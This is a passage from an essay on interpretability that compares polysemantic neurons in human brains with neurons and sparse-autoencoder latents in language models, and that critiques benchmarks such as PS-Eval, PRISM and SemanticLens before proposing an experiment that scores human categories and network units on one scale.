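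The two results may concern different neurons. The 2025 experiment followed neurons that had already responded to a person or place, while Yan and Hayden included every neuron they could record. *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2026) reports that separate groups of neurons handle content and context, and that their coordinated activity supports memories of an item in its context. A sample that mixed these groups would contain both neurons with stable responses and neurons whose responses depend on the setting.

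The responses of neurons outside the memory system also depend on context. Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, recorded neurons in the left prefrontal cortex while people listened to sentences and stories. The neurons responded selectively to certain word meanings, and their activity reflected what a word meant in its sentence rather than how it sounded. A neuron could therefore respond to one meaning of a homonym like "bank" and not the other.

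How selective these neurons look depends partly on the size of the categories. Jamali and colleagues used embeddings to sort the words into nine groups, including actions ("walked", "threw") and states ("happy", "hurt"). A neuron that responds most to action words, whether about walking or throwing, has a single meaning only if "action" counts as one meaning. Yan and Hayden instead measured how far apart a neuron's preferred nouns were. The same neuron might count as selective by the first measure but not the second, so the contrast between selective prefrontal neurons and mixed hippocampal ones is partly due to how they were measured.

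Yan and Hayden allow for concept cells. They suggest a continuum in which isolated pictures encourage the brain to devote neurons to single things, while fast natural speech encourages it to share neurons among several things. The sleep study by Niediek and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that concept cells depend on isolated pictures. Patients learned a story about the things in their pictures and then retold it. Concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more when patients recalled the cell's preferred item than when they recalled other items, before any picture appeared. But the story included at most 12 items, so the same neurons could have responded to many things it left out. A better test would use pictures to find concept cells, then play the patient several hours of speech that mentions the preferred person along with thousands of other things.

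### What would follow if human neurons are polysemantic

The evidence so far suggests that some human neurons respond to one person across pictures and names, that many of these probably also respond to things no experiment has tried, and that an unknown proportion of neurons may respond to a wide range of unrelated words. If that proportion is large, it would support the prediction argument's claim that working minds do not consist of single-meaning parts. It could also support the argument's weaker step, from brains to networks. Yan and Hayden argue that language involves a vast number of concepts but only a few come up at once, so a brain can let them share neurons with little risk of confusion. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks packed features together under the same conditions. Brains and networks would then be under a common pressure, which matters more to the argument than whether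 their neurons resemble each other.

But the recordings do not show that this pressure is the cause. Artificial neurons can become polysemantic even when a network has enough of them to give each feature its own, and the same could be true of biological neurons. Polysemantic brain cells would at most be a reason to expect polysemantic neurons in artificial networks, which researchers have already found. Researchers still disagree about whether other units, such as SAE latents, can have single meanings.

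Brain recordings could bear on that dispute too. In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) combine theoretical results on recovering separate features from neurons that mix them. They argue that networks trained to classify things learn the underlying features in a mixed form, and that methods which assume only a few features are active at once can then separate them. If the hippocampus mixes its features in a similar way, its neurons could be thoroughly polysemantic while directions in its activity had single meanings. Yan and Hayden's modules do not test this, because they compress 498 neurons into 13 components. Bricken and colleagues, by contrast, looked for 4,096 latents in 512 neurons. It would be surprising if each of Yan and Hayden's components had a single meaning, since there are only 13 for the vocabulary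 of six stories.

None of this would show that human concepts have several meanings. Rey and colleagues cite an estimate that up to a million neurons help to represent each concept. A concept can be distinct even if every one of those neurons also helps to represent other concepts, just as "cat" and "car" are different words although they share two letters. Conversely, a neuron that responded to all games and nothing else would be monosemantic, but it would not provide a definition of "game".

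## How network units compare with human word senses and categories

Dictionaries list word senses, and psychologists have collected ratings of how well things fit everyday categories. Researchers can therefore compare network units directly with human meanings without first settling what a concept is, though it is hard to decide what counts as a match.

### Testing latents on ambiguous words

If each SAE latent represents a single word sense, then "space" should activate one latent in a sentence about astronauts and another in a sentence about someone's teeth. Minegishi and colleagues based a test called PS-Eval on this expectation. They took sentence pairs from the Word-in-Context dataset and kept only those whose shared word is a single token in GPT-2 small. This left 1,112 pairs, half labeled "same meaning" and half labeled "different meaning".

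GPT-2 reads both sentences of a pair. The researchers find the SAE latent that is most active at the target word in each sentence and check whether it is the same one both times:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same top latent | Right (true positive) | Wrong (false positive) |
| Different top latents | Wrong (false negative) | Right (true negative) |

Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs that have the same top latent, and specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs that have different ones. Precision is the share of pairs with the same top latent that really do have the same meaning. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

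$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For SAEs trained on GPT-2's fourth layer, accuracy rose from 60% with about 6,000 latents to 67% with about 49,000, but doubling the number of latents again brought no further gain. Guessing would give 50%. A public SAE for GPT-2 small scored 66%. Its top latent was the same for 94% of the same-meaning pairs, but also for 62% of the different-meaning pairs. Public SAEs for Pythia-70M and for Gemma 2 2B, a larger and newer Google model, scored 51% and 52%.

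Minegishi and colleagues also compared three rules for deciding which latents stay active. ReLU, the standard rule, sets negative values to zero. JumpReLU also removes positive values below a threshold, and TopK keeps only the *k* largest values. Engineers introduced the two newer rules because they give better reconstructions for the same number of active latents. On PS-Eval, however, ReLU had the highest F1 score, 0.762. The best scores in the detailed results were 0.667 for JumpReLU and 0.655 for TopK. The researchers concluded that better reconstruction with fewer latents does not necessarily produce single-meaning latents.

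Their conclusion may be right, but F1 is a poor basis for the ranking. Half of the pairs have the same meaning, so an SAE that gave both members of every pair the same latent would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.667. The JumpReLU SAE came close to this, with a recall of 0.995 and a precision of 0.5. TopK ranked below it, yet its recall of 0.62 and precision of 0.69 imply that it was right about 67% of the time. ReLU's lead over TopK is also uncertain. Its F1 and recall imply an accuracy of 72%, but elsewhere the paper reports 66% for a ReLU SAE of the same size in the same layer.

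Deeper layers separated different meanings better, with specificity rising from about the sixth of GPT-2's twelve layers. This is plausible because a network starts with the token alone and adds context layer by layer. But specificity rises whenever the top latents vary more, whatever the reason. Minegishi and colleagues point out that if an SAE's top latents were random, the same one would almost never appear twice, so specificity would be close to 100% even though the SAE would be right on only half of the pairs. The same caution applies to SAEs trained on the output of attention, the part of a layer that moves information between words. These SAEs had high specificity but low F1.

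### What a wrong answer means

Some of the labels in PS-Eval are disputable. PS-Eval gives the "space" between someone's teeth the same meaning as an open "space" in the jungle, and a different meaning from the "space" where astronauts walk. A reader could reasonably give the jungle clearing a third meaning, since people can stop in a clearing but not in a gap between teeth. If careful readers would reject a fifth of the labels, an SAE that agreed with those readers on every pair would score only 80%.

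Even when a label is correct, a wrong answer does not show that a latent has several meanings. Suppose "bank" means a financial institution in two sentences, one about mortgages and one about a robbery. An SAE with separate latents for the two subjects would get the pair wrong because it draws a finer distinction than the dictionary. An SAE with one latent for "bank" in any sense would make errors on pairs that contrast money with rivers. The latents in both cases are monosemantic but do not correspond to dictionary senses.

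A right answer can also be misleading. One pair of sentences contrasts a ball (the dance) that is emptying out before a fire alarm with a ball that rolls into a corner pocket. Minegishi and colleagues worked out which tokens the top latent for each sentence makes more likely. For the corner-pocket sentence, these included "player" and "handler", which suit a ball in a game. For the dance sentence, they included "oons", "istics" and "park", and the researchers read "park" as a sign of the social event. A simpler explanation is that the three tokens complete "balloons", "ballistics" and "ballpark". The two latents differ, as the label requires, but the one for the dance sentence seems to concern the spelling of "ball" rather than dancing.

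Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the most active latent may reflect something other than the word's meaning, and suggest comparing the full set of active latents. People could also rate on a scale how related the two uses of a word are, as Trott and Bergen's volunteers did. If the overlap in latents followed those ratings, researchers could compare an SAE with human judgement on pairs where neither "same" nor "different" seems right.

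### The same word or the same meaning

The latent for "balloons" and "ballpark" raises the question of how much of what looks like mixed meaning is really a response to spelling. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, separate the two by comparing four kinds of sentence pair, here illustrated with "bank":

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | A bank that lends money, twice | A bank that lends money and a river bank |
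| Different words | A bank and a lender | A bank and a kick |

They chose 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, a collection of texts in which people have marked each word's WordNet sense. They recorded neuron activations at the target word in nine language models with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters. To compare two uses, they took the cosine similarity of the activations, which is 1 when the two lists of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

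In all nine models, pairs with the same word and the same meaning were the most similar, and pairs that shared neither were the least. Between them, sharing only a word produced more overlap than sharing only a meaning. In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the averages were 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa express the difference as a ratio:

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{S_{\text{word only}} - S_{\text{meaning only}}}{S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{neither}}}$$

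Here each $S$ is the average similarity for one kind of pair. Suppose a shared word adds $w$ to the similarity and a shared meaning adds $m$, whatever else the pair has in common. The ratio is then $(w-m)/(w+m)$, which is zero when the two matter equally. In GPT-2 the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. On this assumption, the shared word accounts for about 87% of the combined effect in the first layer and nearly two thirds in the last.

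Some of this overlap is unavoidable. A network starts with the same numbers for both kinds of bank, and the ratio for those numbers is already between 0.7 and 0.9. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the networks add to the overlap they start with, because in most models the ratio is slightly higher in the first layer than at the start. In GPT-2, however, the ratio is below its starting value from the second layer on. GPT-2 seems to respond strongly to word form at first and less strongly as it uses more of the context.

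Seven of the nine models also process text from left to right. At the word "bank" in "The bank was muddy", such a model has not yet reached "muddy", so it has no context to separate the two meanings. Human readers had the same problem with "newspaper" in Frazier and Rayner's sentences, where the clue came last. Processing order can't be the whole explanation, because BERT and ELECTRA, which process the entire sentence at once, show the same pattern.

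The comparison is also uneven because two occurrences of "bank" are exactly the same word, while synonyms seldom mean exactly the same thing. The study may therefore underestimate the effect of shared meaning. It also deliberately used words whose two senses were far apart, with an average WordNet similarity of 0.16 and none above 0.5. The results therefore apply to cases like the two kinds of bank, and much less to closer senses, such as newspaper companies and newsprint.

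### How many neurons this reclassifies

A researcher who counts neurons as polysemantic when they respond to unrelated meanings will include neurons that respond to a word regardless of its meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that such neurons are not evidence of superposition, because the network has not packed two concepts into one neuron. They applied standard polysemanticity scores to their data. Among inputs with ambiguous words, about 57% of the input pairs that activated neurons flagged as polysemantic shared a word form.

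A neuron could respond to both kinds of bank and also to Korean text, and it would still be polysemantic if the two banks were discounted, so it does not follow that 57% of the neurons were wrongly flagged. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the scores for word form, between 6.5% and 10.4% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2 lost the label. They call this reduction a conservative lower bound because they corrected only for the 50 neurons that responded most reliably to each word. The true reduction may be larger, but the study does not show that most polysemantic neurons are word detectors.

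They also sorted neurons by how differently each responded to the two senses of a word. A neuron was "sense-selective" if its average activations for the two senses were more than two standard deviations apart, and "sense-blind" if they were less than half a standard deviation apart and the neuron was reasonably active. Under 1% of neurons in the smaller models were sense-selective for a given word. But in GPT-2, removing the neurons selective for one sense made the model's predictions worse, mainly in sentences that used that sense. Removing the same number of sense-blind neurons had little effect on sentences using either sense. So a neuron's response to both kinds of bank isn't evidence that the network confuses them, since other neurons can respond differently to each.

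"Sense-blind" is a loose category. Ait Hou and Hwa describe a latent in a GPT-2 SAE that was sense-blind for 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and conclude that it encodes word form. But those words have 232 different forms, and the latent was active on 47.5% of all inputs. It may fail to separate the senses of "church" because it separates hardly anything, rather than because it responds to one spelling.

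Between 18% and 36% of the SAE latents active for an ambiguous word were sense-blind, depending on the model and layer. An SAE with 128,000 latents did about as badly as one with 32,000. Similarly, accuracy on PS-Eval stopped improving at about 49,000 latents. A larger dictionary may separate God from Godzilla, as Scott Alexander guessed, but these results give no reason to expect that it will always separate the senses of a word.

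### Scoring the spread of a unit's inputs

PS-Eval and the four-way comparison both need sentences in which people have already marked the senses. Another approach uses a second model to measure how much a unit's inputs differ from one another.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a unit in a language model responds to one meaning or several. For each unit, PRISM collects 1,000 passages from the top 1% of its activations and sorts them into five groups by similarity in meaning. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, writes a short description of what each group shares. PRISM then turns the five descriptions into embeddings and averages the cosine similarity of every pair. The unit counts as monosemantic if the descriptions are alike and polysemantic if they differ widely.

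PRISM's descriptions of one GPT-2 XL neuron covered quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. OpenAI had listed this neuron as possibly monosemantic. It may respond to several things, or it may respond only to the word "a", which appears in passages about time periods ("a week") and personal experiences ("I had a great time"). Gemini saw which words activated the neuron most, but only after PRISM had grouped whole passages, which can differ in subject even when the same word activates the neuron.

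Kopf and colleagues examined about 60 units in each of four sets, two of neurons and two of SAE latents. Latents from Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, had the most consistent descriptions in every layer tested. Descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model, were often little more consistent than descriptions drawn at random from different units. Consistency did not steadily rise or fall with depth.

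They also tested whether the descriptions were accurate. Gemini wrote new passages to fit each description, and the researchers checked whether these activated the unit more than ordinary text did. The score is the probability that a fitting passage produces the higher activation, so 0.5 is chance. The results below give the average for all five descriptions and for the best of the five:

| Units | Average description | Best of five |
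|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 small SAE latents | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE latents | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The best-of-five figures are inflated, because the best of five descriptions borrowed from other GPT-2 XL neurons still scored 0.65. The Gemma Scope latents had the most consistent descriptions but the least accurate ones. Five descriptions can agree because they are all equally vague. The test may also underrate the latents' descriptions, since it averages activation over a long passage, and a latent that fires strongly on one word might barely change the average. Either way, agreement among descriptions is weak evidence that a unit has a single meaning. The check against human judgement was also small, with one of the paper's co-authors rating six units.

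Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, apply the same idea to networks that classify images, but skip the descriptions. They take the images that activate a neuron most strongly, usually 30 of them, and crop each to the part that matters. A model such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, converts every crop into an embedding $\mathbf{v}_i$. A neuron's "clarity" is the average similarity between its $n$ crops:

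$$\text{clarity} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{v}_j)$$

For the polysemanticity score, a clustering program divides the crops into two groups, $A$ and $B$, and compares their totals:

$$\text{polysemanticity} = 1 - \cos\Big(\sum_{i \in A} \mathbf{v}_i,\ \sum_{j \in B} \mathbf{v}_j\Big)$$

More than 200 people took part in studies that compared such scores with human judgements of the same kinds of image, and the correlations were above 0.74. This is much better support than PRISM has. The correlations show that the scores capture how varied a neuron's strongest examples look to people, which is not quite the same as how many meanings the neuron has.

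### How a spread score treats games

Wittgenstein's example shows where the two can differ. Suppose that a unit responds to four games and that an embedding records three attributes of each:

| Game | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Chess | Competitive, skilful, uses a board |
| Football | Competitive, skilful, uses a ball |
| Throwing a ball at a wall | Uses a ball, solitary, repetitive |
| Patience | Solitary, uses cards, depends on luck |

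The cosine similarity of two games is then the number of attributes they share, divided by three. Chess and football score 2/3. Football and throwing a ball score 1/3, as do throwing a ball and patience, and the other three pairs score zero. The unit's clarity is the average of these six scores, 0.22. The best division into two groups pairs chess with football, and throwing a ball with patience. The two groups share only the ball, and the polysemanticity score is 0.89.

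Suppose instead that a unit responds to two pictures of cats and two of cars. The cats share two of their three attributes, as do the cars, but no cat shares any attribute with a car. This unit's clarity is also 0.22, and its polysemanticity is 1. Clarity therefore doesn't distinguish a unit for games from a unit for cats and cars, and polysemanticity barely does. Dreyer and colleagues recognize part of the problem, noting that clarity is low for very abstract concepts whose examples look unrelated at first glance.

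Games may score better with real embeddings, which come from models trained on human writing or captions, where people use the word "game" for all four. If we add "people call it a game" as a fourth attribute of each, clarity rises to 0.42 and polysemanticity falls to 0.61. Adding "cat" and "car" to the other unit's inputs raises its clarity only to 0.25 and leaves its polysemanticity at 1. But the games now score better because the embedding already contains the human category, so a researcher could not use that score to test whether GAME meets a standard independent of human habits.

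An average also doesn't show whether intermediate cases connect two examples, as they do for chess and patience but not for cats and cars. Until someone uses a score that measures this, a high polysemanticity value could mean either that a unit mixes unrelated things or that it represents a category like games.

### Categories and typical members in language models

These scores depend on embeddings that group things roughly as people do. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' own embeddings do this. They digitized ratings from three 1970s studies, two by Eleanor Rosch and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. They took embeddings of the items from more than 40 models, had a program sort them into as many groups as there were human categories, and measured how well those groups matched the human ones.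 On their scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match.

The average was about 0.45 for static embeddings, the numbers a model assigns to a word before it processes any context, and about 0.55 in each model's best layer. Size made little difference. A version of BERT with 340 million parameters reached 0.60, which equalled or beat models a hundred times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that learn from which words occur near one another, did almost as well as recent models at their best, so a network apparently doesn't need sophisticated understanding to group chairs with tables and apples with pears.

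The models did much worse on typicality. For most of them, scores calculated from the embeddings correlated with human ratings at below 0.2. Rosch and Mervis's counts of shared attributes had matched typicality far more closely, but they used different items and attributes that people had listed. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss their internal structure.

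That goes further than the typicality result alone supports, because the correlations come from static embeddings. A model might represent typicality in later layers, where it has combined the word with its context. One direction of an embedding could also encode typicality without this showing up in the overall distance between two words. To look for the single-peaked unit that prototype theory suggests, a researcher would have to correlate each latent's activation with item typicality within each category.

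Shani and colleagues also developed a way to score human categories and model clusters on the same scale. For a set of items $X$ sorted into groups $C$, the score is

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta D$$

The first term is how many bits of information an item's group gives about the item's identity. Eight items in two groups of four give 1 bit, because knowing the group halves the number of possibilities. The second term, $D$, is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group, and $\beta$ sets how much $D$ counts. A low score means the grouping is simple and group members lie close together.

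By this measure, human categories are less efficient than the models' clusters. Shani and colleagues suggest that people accept the inefficiency because it preserves distinctions that are useful in varied situations. But the clusters were made with k-means, which is designed to minimise squared distances from the cluster centres, and $D$ measures those distances. If both groupings are scored in the model's embedding space, as the formula implies, the clusters have an advantage on half of the measure. People may have sorted the items efficiently by similarities that the embedding leaves out.

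### Human categories and units on one scale

That score applies to a complete sorting of many items into groups, so it can't show whether GAME is more or less unified than a particular latent. None of the other studies above makes that comparison either, although the fairness argument depends on it. PS-Eval and the work on word form treat human senses as the correct answers, and PRISM and SemanticLens score only network units.

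An experiment could compare human categories with network units by treating each category as though it were a unit. Researchers would collect a few thousand short texts and ask people how well the thing described in each one fits a category, such as games, furniture or odd numbers. They would also ask how natural it would be to call the thing "paper" or "a bank". Averaging the ratings would give each category or word one number per text, and a neuron or SAE latent would also produce one number for each text. For comparison, the researchers would add some deliberate mixtures, such as the ratings for cats combined with those for cars.

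Every list would then go through Bricken and colleagues' prediction test. Judges who did not know whether a list came from people or a network would read texts from across the list's range, write a short description, and say how many different things it covered. A second group would use only the description to predict the numbers for new texts. Each list would get one score for how well the predictions matched the actual numbers and another for how much the judges disagreed. Since latents are usually inactive and human ratings often fall in the middle of a scale, the researchers would have to compare lists that are high on a similar share of the texts, and use ranks instead of raw values.

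Human categories would have an unfair advantage because they already have names. A judge could write "games", and the second group would make nearly the same judgements as the people who supplied the ratings. This would show that people share the category, but not that it has a single content. The researchers should therefore run the test twice, the second time forbidding the judges to use the category's name or a synonym. Odd numbers should score almost as well in the second version, because "whole numbers that leave a remainder when divided by two" works as well as the name. If Wittgenstein was right, games should score much worse. A latent that has no ready-made name should score about the same both times.

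In the second version, if the critics are right, GAME and "paper" should score no better than typical latents, and perhaps worse. Defenders who object only to unrelated contents would expect "paper" to score well above the mixture of cats and cars, and "bank" to score close to that mixture. If most latents scored below "paper" and near "bank", the looseness of ordinary concepts would be a weak defense of those latents.
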